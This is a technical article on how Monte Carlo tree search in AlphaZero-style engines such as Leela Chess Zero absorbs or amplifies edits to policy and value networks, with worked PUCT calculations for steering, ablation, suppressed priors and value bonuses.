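# How Monte Carlo tree search absorbs or amplifies edits to policy and value networks

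## How the search uses the network, and where an edit can enter

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a program that learns chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It chooses moves using a neural network and a Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and returns a quick estimate of which moves are worth trying and who stands better. The search follows possible continuations one at a time, spending most of its effort on those that have turned out well so far. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0, or just Leela) is an openly available chess engine with the same design. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions per second, against 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish, and still beat Stockfish in a match without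 losing a game. AlphaZero made up for examining fewer positions by using the network to narrow the search to a few promising lines.

Researchers edit such networks to find out how they work or to make them play differently. An edit here means any deliberate change to what the network outputs. Many of these experiments test the network alone, one position at a time, whereas a playing program may call the network hundreds or thousands of times for a single move and combine the outputs. An edit that changes the network's top move can therefore leave the program's move unchanged. A slight shift in the evaluations can also add up over the tree until the program plays a different move. Whether the search absorbs or amplifies an edit depends a good deal on where in the search the edit enters.

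### What the network outputs

For a position s, the network returns a policy p and a value v. The policy gives each legal move a probability. The value estimates the result for the side whose turn it is, on a scale from -1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Silver and colleagues describe training the network by gradient descent, which moves v towards the actual results of self-play games and p towards the distribution of visits that the search produced in the same positions.

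According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, Leela's value head instead returns separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and in the simplest case the search uses only the win probability minus the loss probability. In that case, an edit that moves probability from the draw equally to the win and the loss would not change the difference or the search. Leela also has a third output that estimates how many moves remain in the game, which the engine can use to prefer shorter wins.

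All of these outputs come from one shared trunk. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, describe AlphaZero's chess network as 19 shared residual blocks followed by three layers that lead only to the value and two that lead only to the policy. The Leela network that Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) study in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* has 15 transformer layers and about 95 million parameters, and its final layer feeds all three output heads. The shared-trunk layout is still standard, and *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses it for its baseline.

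A change in the trunk usually moves policy and value together. Shifting the policy alone requires an edit inside the policy head or to its output. Sandmann and colleagues did this in one experiment, where the policy head read from the second-to-last layer while the other heads kept the full network. They also steered the trunk and scored the result on the policy's top move. If they had run a search with the steered network, any effect of the steering vector on the value would also have entered the search.

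### One iteration of the search

The search builds a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves, with the current position at the root. For every move a in a position s it keeps a prior P(s,a), which is the probability from the policy head, a visit count N(s,a), and Q(s,a), the mean of all evaluations found below that move so far. Each iteration starts at the root and at every node follows the move with the highest

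Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) counts the visits to the position itself. This rule goes by the name PUCT. The bonus after the plus sign is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as visits to the move pile up, and the constant c sets how much the bonus counts against Q. In Leela c is 1.745 by default and grows slowly with the visit count. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the rule pulls the shares of visits towards a formula in which the prior counts for less as the search grows.

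A move without visits has no Q yet, so the rule needs a stand-in, the first-play urgency. AlphaZero uses 0, the value of a draw. Leela takes the Q of the parent position and subtracts an amount that depends on the summed priors of the moves it has already visited, on the reasoning that moves with low priors are probably worse. A policy edit thus has a second way into Leela's search: raising the prior of a visited move lowers the stand-in for every move still waiting. (In the self-play games that produced the training data for Sandmann and colleagues' network, unvisited root moves entered at +1, a certain win, and so each of them got at least one visit.)

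When the path reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. The policy head supplies the priors for the moves from that position. The search then passes the value back along the path and averages it into Q at each node, flipping the sign at every ply (one move by one side) because what is good for White is equally bad for Black.

The engine scores checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule exactly, without using the network, so no edit to the network can change them. Inside the search, Leela by default counts even a position's second occurrence as a draw. These scores matter most in sharp positions and endgames, where many paths reach the end of the game within a few moves.

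When the budget runs out, the program plays the root move with the most visits, which may not be the move with the highest Q. With a budget of one node, the search evaluates only the root, and Leela plays the policy's top move.

### Five nodes by hand

Suppose White is to move and has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1 and the first-play urgency 0. The first visit evaluates the root itself at +0.1. The next four visits run as follows, with all values from White's side.

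| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Path | Value that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | -0.2 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B, then reply b1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B, then reply b2 | 0 (draw by rule) |

On the second visit, all Q values are still 0, so the search picks A, the move with the highest prior. Black is to move after A, and the network returns +0.2 for Black, which is -0.2 for White. On the third visit, A scores -0.2 + 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 0.22, while B, which has no visits yet, scores 0 + 0.3 × √2 = 0.42.

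The fourth visit goes through B to a new position after Black's reply b1, which has a prior of 0.7. White's mean for B rises to 0.4. On the fifth visit, b1 has a Q of -0.5 for Black, so the selection rule picks the other reply, b2, despite its prior of 0.3. That reply ends the game in a draw by rule, so the search backs up an exact 0 without calling the network. B now has a mean of 0.27 and three visits, A has one visit and C has none. The program plays B, although the policy gave A twice the probability.

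Leela's first-play urgency could have changed the order of visits. Before the third visit, the root's mean is -0.05, the average of +0.1 and -0.2. B would have started at -0.05 minus the reduction, and any reduction above 0.15 would have sent the third visit back to A.

Now suppose that the priors in this example came from an edit, and that the original network gave 0.6 to B and 0.3 to A. The edit changes the program's move from B to A in a one-node search, but with these values it makes no difference to the result of a five-node search. The unedited search visits B, b1, b2 and then A, which is a different order, but it ends with the same five positions in its tree and the same visit counts.

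### Kinds of edit

Steering adds a fixed vector, scaled by a strength, to the network's internal activations at some layer. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, built such vectors for Maia, a family of chess networks that predict the moves of human players at a given rating. For each of three tactical motifs, they used 40 puzzles to fit vectors that made the solutions more likely. The vectors for all three motifs took 1,152 stored numbers in total, compared with 663,552 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same layers. They ran the networks without search. In a single evaluation, the output changes fairly smoothly with the strength of the edit. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) scaled individual features in a chess network and found an average absolute correlation of 0.96 between the scaling factor and the policy output.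 The result of a search may not change as smoothly, because the program plays the move with the most visits, and that choice jumps from one move to another.

Ablation removes a part of the network, typically by setting its output to zero. In one mate-in-two puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues zeroed a single entry out of 4,096 in one attention head of Leela, and the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. A cruder method is to disable units at random. Fujita (2021), in *AlphaDDA*, wanted a trained AlphaZero program to play down to weaker opponents, and one version switched off randomly chosen units in the policy and value heads, up to 95% of them when the program was winning. This left the trunk intact but degraded both outputs.

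A third option leaves every activation alone and changes which layer an output head reads, as in Sandmann and colleagues' experiment with the second-to-last layer. One can also change the output numbers directly. *When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this for the board games Gomoku and Go. A hand-written module scored moves for tactical urgency, and the softer version of the edit multiplied each prior by an exponential of that score, then rescaled the results to sum to one.

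Changes to the weights, such as fine-tuning or low-rank updates (LoRA), are also edits, but in practice they affect every call to the network. A steering vector or a change to the output numbers can be turned on or off for each call, so it is easy to choose where in the tree it applies.

### Places of application

A root-only edit acts only when the program evaluates the current position. Li and colleagues tested a module that changed the priors at the root, while deeper positions kept the network's own priors and the value head never received the module's scores. A stricter version allows only forcing moves at the root whenever there are any. With this version in Gomoku, the share of root visits on tactical moves rose from 5.0% to 66.5%, while the network's own probability for such moves stayed at 2.5%. This confirms that the edit acted where they intended, but it doesn't show whether the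 search absorbs the edit, because the strict version removes the alternatives and all searches had the same budget of 32 simulations.

The formulas alone imply that editing the value only at the root has almost no effect on the choice of move. PUCT compares the Q values of the root's moves, none of which includes the root's own evaluation. That evaluation has no influence on the choice in AlphaZero and a little in Leela, where first-play urgency uses the root's mean value, an average of N evaluations that includes the root's own.

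An every-node edit applies the same vector at each network call, across thousands of different positions, and may shift the output by a different amount in each. It also affects both players, so a policy edit towards sacrifices makes the program look first at either player's sacrifices. A constant bonus on the value favours whichever side is to move. Because the search flips the value's sign between players, the bonus lowers the estimate at one depth and raises it at the next.

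An edit meant to favour one player throughout, or to model an opponent with particular habits, has to apply only at nodes where one side is to move. A third version of AlphaDDA does something similar, but it changes the search score instead of the network. Its search favours positions whose value is near the game's recent average when the opponent is to move, and near the opposite of that average when the program is to move, so a program that is winning looks for moves that give the opponent the advantage.

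Stored evaluations complicate root-only edits. Sandmann and colleagues note that Leela's search evaluates a position once, when it first reaches it, and from this we can infer two problems. First, if a program keeps part of the old tree after a move, it has already evaluated the new root as an inner node, without the edit. It doesn't call the network again, so an edit that waits for a new call never acts. Overwriting the stored priors at the start of each search only partly fixes this, because the visits already in the tree followed the old priors. Second, if the program saves the edited evaluation of the root and the same position appears deeper in the tree or in a later search, the edit acts there too. The safe approach is to start every search with an empty tree and an empty evaluation cache, and to check, as Li and colleagues did, that the network's own outputs are identical with the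 edit on and off.

### Absorbed and amplified

Comparing the edited and unedited programs on the same positions, at one node and again at N nodes, shows how search affects an edit. The search absorbs the edit if the difference in the moves they play shrinks as N grows, and amplifies it if the difference grows. Sandmann and colleagues' readout experiment provides numbers for this comparison. It applied the edit at every node and used 8,648 chess puzzles that the unedited policy gets wrong even though the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer. The first two rows give the share of puzzles in which Leela played the right first move, and the other two are calculated from them.

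| Nodes | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Edited readout | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Gap in points | 43.7 | 21.6 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Edited failures per unedited failure | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Measured by the gap in percentage points, the search has absorbed half of the edit at 8 nodes and nearly all of it at 800, but both programs are approaching 100%, where no large gap is possible. Measured by failures, the edited program still misses about a third fewer puzzles than the unedited one at 800 nodes. Both measures show absorption by 2,048 nodes, but at very different speeds, so any claim that search "washes out" an edit should include the measure and the node budget.

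Value edits need a different starting point. With a search budget of one node, the policy alone picks the move, so a pure value edit has no effect, and any effect at a larger budget would count as growth from zero. A fairer comparison starts from the smallest budget at which the search has visited every serious candidate move, or records the change in value alongside the change in move.

The small tree from before gives an example of such growth. In this example, the priors are unedited, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for A, but a value edit responds to some feature of the positions after A and makes every evaluation below A +0.5 for White. Before the edit, the first of these evaluations was -0.2. At one node the program plays B, with or without the edit. At five nodes it still plays B, by three visits to one. The sixth, seventh and eighth visits all go to A, and at eight nodes A leads by four visits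 to three.

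## What the search formula implies for an edited policy

In the five-node example, the search corrected a policy edit almost at once, but only because of the particular values it got back. The PUCT rule lets us calculate more generally how many visits a better move needs to overtake one that an edit has favoured, and how long a move stays unexamined after an edit has pushed its prior close to zero. We derive these results from the rule rather than measure them, and use Leela's default of c = 1.745 unless stated otherwise.

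### How prior and value divide the visits

Let q(a) be the mean value of move a so far and y(a) its share of the N visits. If we ignore the 1 in the denominator, the PUCT score becomes

q(a) + λ · P(a) / y(a), with λ ≈ c / √N

Each visit lowers the bonus of the highest-scoring move, so over time the scores level out. Once they all equal some number α, the shares are

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α - q(a))

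where α lies just above the best q and makes the shares add up to one. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, derive the shares in this way. Grill and colleagues had reached the same formula in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* as the solution to an optimisation problem. They showed that the visit shares follow the distribution y that maximises

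Σ q(a) · y(a) - λ · KL(P, y)

The sum is the average value of a move drawn from y. KL(P, y), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of P(a) · log(P(a) / y(a)) and measures how far y has moved from the prior. The weight λ, exactly c√N / (A + N) for A legal moves, sets how heavily the formula penalizes that divergence. It falls roughly as 1/√N, so a hundred times as many visits reduce the prior's weight to about a tenth.

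If a move has a positive prior, the penalty grows without limit as the move's share of visits goes to zero, so the search never drops the move entirely. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay +1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, and -1 otherwise. Starting from equal priors, the search keeps returning to the worse machine, but that machine's share of visits shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

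Grill and colleagues proved that at each step of the search, PUCT picks the move whose extra visit raises the objective fastest, and that this move never has more than its target share when it is picked. They also proved that the distance between the actual shares and the target is at most (A - 1) / (A + N), which is 3.5 percentage points for 30 legal moves (A) and 800 visits (N). This bound assumes a constant target, which requires fixed values, but in a real search the values change as the tree deepens.

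For a root-only edit, the assumption is reasonable. The edit changes how many visits each root move gets, but the original network still evaluates the positions below, so q settles towards what the unedited search would have found. An edit at every node also changes q, because it changes which replies the search averages over. The formula still describes each node, but the values that go into it may be wrong.

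### Overtaking a favoured move at the root

Suppose that an edit gives the root's two legal moves priors of 0.95 and 0.05, and that the move with the smaller prior is better by D. It takes the lead when both shares are one half. Setting y to 1/2 for both moves gives α - q = 2λP for each, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

D = 2λ · (0.95 - 0.05)

With λ = c/√N, the better move overtakes at about

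N = (2c · (0.95 - 0.05) / D)²

This is 247 visits for D = 0.2 and 24,700 for D = 0.02, which is one percentage point of expected score. Dropping the 1 from the denominator makes little difference (247 instead of 243 in the first case).

By the same equation, the edit still decides the move after N visits only if the two moves differ in value by less than 1.8c/√N, which is 0.31 at 100 visits and 0.11 at 800. The gap is usually far larger in tactical puzzles, where only one move wins, which fits the quick recovery that Sandmann and colleagues measured in Leela. In a quiet position with several reasonable moves, the edit can decide the move for much longer. If two moves are exactly equal in value, the formula reduces to y = P, and the edited prior decides between them at any number of visits. This happens in drawn endgames where several moves hold the draw.

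Other playable moves delay the overtaking further. If the two competing moves each have a third of the visits when their counts become equal, and other moves share the remaining third, the required N is 2.25 times as large, or about 555 for D = 0.2.

These figures leave out the growth of c during the search. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) gives AlphaZero's formula, in which c is a starting value plus log((N + base + 1) / base). Leela also multiplies the logarithm by a factor, and Lc0's *Engine parameters* gives defaults of about 3.89 for the factor and 38,739 for the base. The growth is negligible at 247 visits. By 24,700 visits, c has more than doubled, to 3.67, but the better move is still far behind. The table shows the better move's share of visits, starting from its edited prior of 0.05.

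| Visits | D = 0.2, constant c | D = 0.2, Leela's growing c | D = 0.02, constant c | D = 0.02, Leela's growing c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 28% | 6% | 6% |
| 800 | 71% | 70% | 7% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 88% | 28% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 90% | 74% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 93% | 92% | 37% |

With Leela's schedule, the overtaking for D = 0.02 happens at about 2.7 million visits instead of 24,700. Between 25,000 and 200,000 visits, λ falls by only about 15%, compared with 65% for a constant c. The usual rule that the prior's influence fades as one over the square root of the visits therefore describes Leela poorly during a long search. At 100,000 visits, a strong root-only edit would still determine the choice between moves that differ by 0.04.

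The constants also vary between set-ups. For a final of the TCEC engine championship, Lc0 ran with a starting c of 2.897, which raises the 247 visits to about 680. Grill and colleagues used MuZero for their experiments. MuZero is a descendant of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, and it rescales its values by the lowest and highest in the tree before applying PUCT. With the same c, a gap of 0.02 in a tree whose values span 0.4 counts as 0.05, and the overtaking happens at 3,900 visits. In a tree that contains both forced wins and forced losses, the same gap counts as 0.01, and the overtaking happens at 99,000 visits.

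Sandmann and colleagues describe how, in normal play, Leela ends the search early once no other move can catch the most visited one. The default setting drops trailing moves somewhat before that point, so it can exclude a better move that would have taken the lead in the last few visits of the budget.

In *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Weichart (2025) used the optimisation view to derive selection rules whose bonus depends partly on how much the evaluations below a move vary. Under such a rule, an edited prior should lose influence faster where the evaluations agree. Weichart compared the rules on pairs of slot machines, giving the better machine a prior of 0.5 or 0.8, and found that the higher prior substantially reduced the losses from playing the worse one. An edit may instead give the better option the smaller prior, a case the experiments did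 not include.

### Moves pushed close to zero

The overtaking formula assumes that q is known for every move, but an unvisited move has only its first-play urgency. The search can't act on the move's quality until it has visited the move once. When the prior is very small, the main delay is the wait for that first visit.

Suppose that the stand-in value lies a gap g below the Q of the leading move. The unvisited move's bonus is c · p · √N, and the leader's own bonus is small by then because it has nearly all the visits. The first visit comes when the unvisited move's bonus closes the gap:

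N = (g / (c · p))²

With a gap of g = 0.3 and a prior of p = 0.01, the simple formula gives an N of about 296. Including the leader's bonus raises N to about 470. This gap is realistic for Leela, where the default reduction is 0.33, scaled by the priors of the moves already visited. With the championship settings, which include a reduction of 0.984, the simple formula gives about 1,150. Because the formula squares p, cutting the prior from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies N by a hundred.

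These priors are the values the search uses after Leela flattens the network's probabilities with a temperature of 1.36. In a position with two legal moves, an edit therefore has to lower the network's output for a move to about 0.002 to give that move a prior of 0.01.

One visit to a suppressed root move is not enough to change the move played. Suppose its first visit comes when the leader has 470 visits, and it turns out to be 0.2 better than the leader. PUCT then sends every visit to the suppressed move, which still needs about 470 of them to draw level, so the program changes its move at roughly 940 visits. The overtaking formula would have given 292, because it treats the value as known from the start. A root move that still has no visits at half the budget can no longer be chosen, however good it is.

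Grill and colleagues pointed out this lag and proposed choosing moves from the target distribution y instead of the visit counts. In the example, a single visit that returns a value 0.2 above the leader's would lift the suppressed move's target share to about 60% at once. The program would then be acting on a single network evaluation, which might be wrong. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, their version using y for acting, searching and learning did much better than MuZero at 5 simulations per step. The two scored about the same from about 24 simulations upwards, once there were more simulations than actions. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also uses this kind of distribution inside the search, drawing moves from it at random in place of PUCT's deterministic choice. A move with a tiny prior then has a small chance of being chosen at every visit, without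 having to wait for a threshold.

If an edit sets a prior to exactly zero, more visits don't help. The bonus is zero for every N, and the propositions by Grill and colleagues require positive priors. The move can enter the search only if its stand-in value alone beats every other score. In Leela, with its reduced stand-in, this almost never happens. The strict Gomoku module by Li and colleagues, which can remove all quiet moves at the root, is an edit of this kind. (The noise that AlphaZero-style programs add to the root's priors in training games would let such a move back in, but they switch it off for normal play.)

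Some programs treat a very small prior almost as if it were zero. The Crazyhouse program drops a move for the rest of the search if its prior is below 0.1% and its evaluation was no better than the parent's. If an edit lowers a move's prior below this threshold, the search will drop the move unless its first evaluation is better than the parent's. A sacrifice whose benefit appears only several moves later would probably be dropped.

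### Replies hidden at every node

An every-node edit can also hide the opponent's best reply. Suppose White is considering a move M that Black can refute by sacrificing a rook. The edit discourages sacrifices throughout the tree and gives this one a prior of 0.01. Black's best visible reply leaves Black at -0.3, so M looks good for White until the search finds the sacrifice. In Leela, with a gap of 0.3, the search first visits the sacrifice after about 470 visits to the position after M.

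AlphaZero would try the sacrifice much sooner, after about 20 visits. Its stand-in of 0 is already better for Black than -0.3, so the search only has to wait until the bonus of the visible reply has shrunk enough. *What the FPU?* (2024), a blog post about the choice of stand-in, criticises the zero because in losing positions it can make the search use over 200 visits, out of a budget of 400 to 800, on moves with tiny priors. Most of those visits are wasted if the network is unedited, but they can help the search find good replies that a network's policy hides.

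The Go engine Leela Zero uses a third rule for the stand-in. According to *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, a forum thread that works through the engine's searches, it takes the network's own value for the parent position and subtracts an adjustment. If a policy edit has left the value head intact, that value may already reflect the refutation. For example, if the network gives Black +0.2 after M and the adjustment is 0.3, the stand-in is -0.1. This is above the visible reply's -0.3, and the sacrifice gets its first visit after about 30 visits. By contrast, Leela's chess engine uses a running average, in which the network's own value soon counts for very little.

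Now suppose that the rook sacrifice works only because of a second one. White has to take the rook, and then Black sacrifices the queen, again with a prior of 0.01. Until the search finds the queen sacrifice, the rook sacrifice looks 0.3 worse for Black than the visible reply. The stand-in gap is 0.3 here too, nearly all visits at the root go through M, and c is constant. The calculation has two steps:

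1. The position after White's forced capture needs about 296 visits before the search first tries the queen sacrifice. All of them have to pass through the rook sacrifice.
2. By then the rook sacrifice has a real Q, 0.3 below the visible reply. Its k-th visit comes when c · 0.01 · √N / k equals 0.3, which is at N = (0.3k / 0.01745)² = 296 · k². For k = 296, N is about 26 million.

So the search needs 296 visits to look at one hidden reply and 296³, or about 26 million, to look at two in a row. A third in the same line would take 296⁷, or about 2 · 10¹⁷, which is far more than any engine can run. The result for two replies is very sensitive to the prior, which enters as a sixth power. Doubling both priors to 0.02 divides the 26 million by 64, giving about 400,000, while doubling both gaps multiplies it by 64. Because a rook is a lot of material, the real gap could well exceed 0.3 unless the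 value head detects the attack.

Counting the leading reply's own bonus raises the estimate from 26 million visits to about 67 million. Leela's growing c lowers the simple estimate to about half a million visits, or just under a million with the leading reply's bonus. A larger c magnifies the prior's contribution. At the root this prolonged a favoured move's lead, but here the leading reply has so many visits that its bonus is close to zero, so the larger c mainly helps the hidden reply. At the 80,000 positions per second that Silver and colleagues reported for AlphaZero, 26 million visits take about five and a half minutes and half a million take about six seconds.

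The stand-in matters even more than c. With AlphaZero's stand-in of zero and the same c of 1.745, the search tries the queen sacrifice after only about nine visits to the rook sacrifice, because Black's visible continuation there is worse still, at -0.6. Those nine visits require about 25,000 visits to the position after M, compared with 67 million under Leela's rule on the same basis. Two engines with the same edited network could therefore behave very differently at the same search budget.

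These numbers all refer to the first time the search looks at the queen sacrifice. The program would change its move only well after that, because the search still has to raise the average value of the rook sacrifice above that of the visible reply, and then lower the average value of M, which already includes millions of favourable evaluations.

The square in the second step is a general property of PUCT. If a discovery requires k visits to a move that looks worse than the leader by a fixed amount, the position above that move needs a number of visits proportional to k². *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) contains a related result for values. In a tree where every position has two moves with equal priors, a single misleading reward α near the root can force an AlphaZero-like search to take on the order of (αT)² steps to reach a position that breadth-first search,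 which examines the tree level by level, finds in T steps.

A root-only edit can't produce the compounding, because it doesn't change the priors on Black's replies. Suppose the unedited network gives each of the two sacrifices a prior of 0.3. With the same gaps and Leela's stand-in, the search first tries the queen sacrifice within about 40 visits to the position after M. Raising M's root prior even to 0.95 would only send visits to M faster, and the unedited network would guide them to the refutation. The edit could still delay visits to a better alternative to M, but that delay follows the overtaking and first-visit formulas and doesn't multiply with depth.

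How soon the search corrects an every-node edit depends heavily on whether the error makes a move look too good or too bad. A move that looks too good becomes the leader and gets nearly all the visits, so the search finds a single hidden refutation below it after the 296 visits given by the simple formula. Suppose instead that White's move B looks too bad because the edit hides White's strong follow-up to a forced reply, and that B has a root prior of 0.3 and looks 0.3 worse than the leader. The search again needs about 296 visits to the position after the forced reply to find the follow-up, but B gets its k-th visit only when the root has had N = (k / 1.745)² visits. That takes about 29,000 root visits, roughly a hundred times as many. An every-node policy edit is thus more likely to make the program permanently miss a good move than play a bad one, at least where only one reply is hidden.

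Frankston and Howard avoid the square, though their aim was speed. At every node, their search distributes the available visits in proportion to the priors instead of choosing moves by PUCT. It then works back up the tree and computes the target distribution y from the values it found. A reply with a prior of 0.01 gets one visit in a hundred, and two such replies in a row, with a forced move between them, get one in ten thousand, so the queen sacrifice would come up after about 10,000 visits to the position after M. However, the search keeps giving Black's visible reply nearly all the visits even after it has found something better. They acknowledge that this is a disadvantage compared with PUCT, but their method often searches a single position more than 40 times faster because it can send whole levels of the tree to the network at once.

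## What averaging over the tree implies for an edited value

When an edit distorts the policy, the search sends its first visits to the wrong moves, but the values it backs up can correct that error. An edit to the value network distorts those values, except for the exact scores of finished games. Its effect on the program's move therefore depends mostly on how the distortion averages out below each root move.

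Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, write the averaging as a running update in which the n-th value v to arrive below a move changes that move's Q by (v - Q) / n. Suppose White is to move at the root and an edit adds e(x) to the evaluation of position x, measured from White's side. For a given set of visits, each root move's Q then shifts by the mean of e(x) over all the evaluations below that move. An equal shift for every root move changes nothing, because PUCT compares the moves with each other. The results below are calculated from this rule, except where a source reports an experiment.

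### An edit at the root alone

If an edit raises only the root's own evaluation by b, the root's mean over N evaluations rises by b/N. For b = 0.4 and N = 800, the increase is 0.0005. The Q values of the root moves do not change, so the edit can influence the search only if the engine uses the parent's value to compute first-play urgency, the value it assigns to unvisited moves.

By default, Leela bases the initial value of an unvisited move on its parent's value, so editing only the root's value can affect which move it chooses. Lc0's parameter list calls this setting "reduction". The alternative setting, "absolute", prevents this by giving every unvisited move the same fixed value. Czech and colleagues' engine CrazyAra also uses a fixed value, -1, so a root-only value edit can't change its choice of move.

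The same holds for AlphaZero, although Leela's documents give different numbers for the stand-in AlphaZero used. The primer gives 0, while Lc0 (2018), the release notes for version 0.19.1, recommends the absolute setting for playing like AlphaZero and gives its default as -1. Both values have the same effect on a root-only value edit. But for the hidden rook sacrifice in the previous section, the simple formula puts the first visit at about 1,600 visits with a stand-in of -1, compared with about 20 with a stand-in of 0.

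Even in Leela, the edit's effect fades quickly. At the first choice, all moves are unvisited and share one stand-in value, so the search picks the move with the highest prior whatever the root's value is. The edit has the most influence at the second choice, when the root's mean has shifted by b/2. In the five-node example with a reduction of 0.2, B scores -0.05 - 0.2 + 0.42 = 0.17 before the third visit, which is less than A's 0.22, so A gets the visit. If an edit had raised the root's evaluation from 0.1 to 0.5, B would have scored 0.37 and received the visit. After a few hundred visits, the edit has almost no effect. For a move with a prior of 0.01 and a gap of 0.3 to the leader, an edit of b = 0.5 brings the first visit forward from about 296 visits to about 292.

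Leela also uses the parent's mean, Q, when it scores a position above 0.8 or below −0.8. In those positions it adds a bonus of at most about 0.03 for shorter wins or longer losses, and part of that bonus scales with Q. A root-only edit could push the mean across the threshold early in the search, but its effect on the mean, b/N, soon becomes too small to do so.

The edit doesn't fade in the Go engine Leela Zero, because the engine's stand-in uses the network's own value for the parent instead of an average. With the same constants, b = 0.2 would narrow the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 for the entire search, and the first visit would come at 33 visits instead of 296. A root-only value edit would then control how widely the program searches at the root. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes how a stand-in that is too high makes the search try every move before going deeper, which keeps it shallow,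 while one that is too low makes the alternatives to the best move wait for many simulations.

### A constant bonus for one player

An edit that adds b in White's favour at every node leaves the search's visits unchanged and only raises the score it reports for White. The network scores a position for the side to move, so the program has to add b when White is to move and subtract it when Black is. Every network-based Q then rises by b from White's point of view, and the order of the moves stays the same at every node. Leela's stand-in value for unvisited moves also rises by b, because it is based on the parent's mean.

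A fixed stand-in for unvisited moves prevents this cancellation. The edit raises the values of visited moves by b relative to unvisited ones at White's nodes, which narrows the search, and lowers them by b at Black's nodes, which widens it. The five-in-a-row program in *What the FPU?* had a similar imbalance without any edit. It used a stand-in of 0 and gave hundreds of moves very few visits, usually just one, whenever the second player was to move, probably because that player's moves mostly scored below 0.

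Exactly scored results break the cancellation in every engine. Suppose White can repeat the position for a draw, worth exactly 0, or play on in a line that the unedited network scores at -0.05. An edit of b = 0.1 raises the line's score to +0.05 but leaves the draw at 0, so White plays on. White's expected score drops from 50% to 47.5%. More visits don't help, because each new network evaluation in the line includes the same extra 0.1.

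The search corrects the mistake only if it reaches finished games. If a share f of the evaluations below the line are exact, and the line's unedited mean is still -0.05, its edited score is

-0.05 + 0.1 · (1 - f)

which falls below 0 once f exceeds one half. That can happen in a simplified endgame but hardly in a middlegame. Leela's defaults extend the reach of exact scores somewhat: when one move in a position gives checkmate, the position before it can also take an exact score. Czech and colleagues go further and remove proven losses by setting the move's Q to minus infinity and its prior to zero. An edited value can't bring such a move back.

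Black's decisions inside the tree go wrong in the opposite direction. A line worth +0.05 to Black now scores -0.05, so the search has Black take a draw that a sound opponent would decline. Unless the program caps its values at 1, an almost won position worth 0.95 to White scores 1.05, which is higher than the score for checkmate. Contempt settings, which make an engine avoid draws against weaker opponents, are designed to produce some of these effects.

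### A constant bonus for the side to move

A programmer who simply adds b to every output of the value head gets this edit instead. From White's side it counts as +b at even depths, where White is to move, and as -b at odd depths. If the subtree below a root move contains 55 evaluations at even depth and 45 at odd depth, its Q shifts by

(55b - 45b) / 100 = 0.1b

Another root move with the opposite split shifts by -0.1b, so the edit changes the difference between the two moves' values by 0.2b. With b = 0.1, this change is 0.02, or one percentage point of expected score. The first move gains only 0.01 relative to an exact draw, so White would refuse the draw only for a line worth more than -0.01 before the edit.

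The balance between depths can be much worse in a small tree. Suppose one root move leaves Black with 30 replies, and the search has visited each of them once. One evaluation is at depth 1 and 30 are at depth 2, so the shift is 29b/31, or about 0.94b. After another root move, Black has a single forced reply and White then has 30 moves, each visited once. The shift is now -30b/32, or about -0.94b. Deeper searches spread the visits over more levels and should bring both shifts closer to zero. In a program that gives hundreds of moves one visit each, as the five-in-a-row program did, the shift could stay large for a long time.

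This edit also changes how soon the search returns to a move it has tried once. The first evaluation of a new move comes from a position where the opponent is to move, so the opponent gets the bonus and the move looks worse by b to the player choosing it. The leading move's value hardly changes because it averages evaluations from many depths. For example, under the simple formula, a move with a prior of 0.01 that is really 0.1 worse than the leader gets a second visit after about 130 visits. With b = 0.2, it looks 0.3 worse and gets its second visit after about 1,180. A positive bonus for the side to move therefore narrows the search at both players' nodes, and a negative one widens it.

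Applying the edit only when White is to move raises the Q of a root move by b times the share of its evaluations at even depth. This increase is 0.55b in the example above and 0.45b with the opposite split. Most of it is a constant bonus for White, which cancels when moves are compared. The remaining difference of 0.1b is half the difference produced by the bonus for the side to move.

### A bonus tied to a feature of the position

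Edits meant to produce a style of play rarely shift all positions equally. Suppose an edit raises the evaluation by b in White's favour whenever a position has some feature, such as the queens being off the board. The Q of a root move then shifts by b times the share of positions evaluated below it that have the feature. That share depends on which player can decide whether the feature appears.

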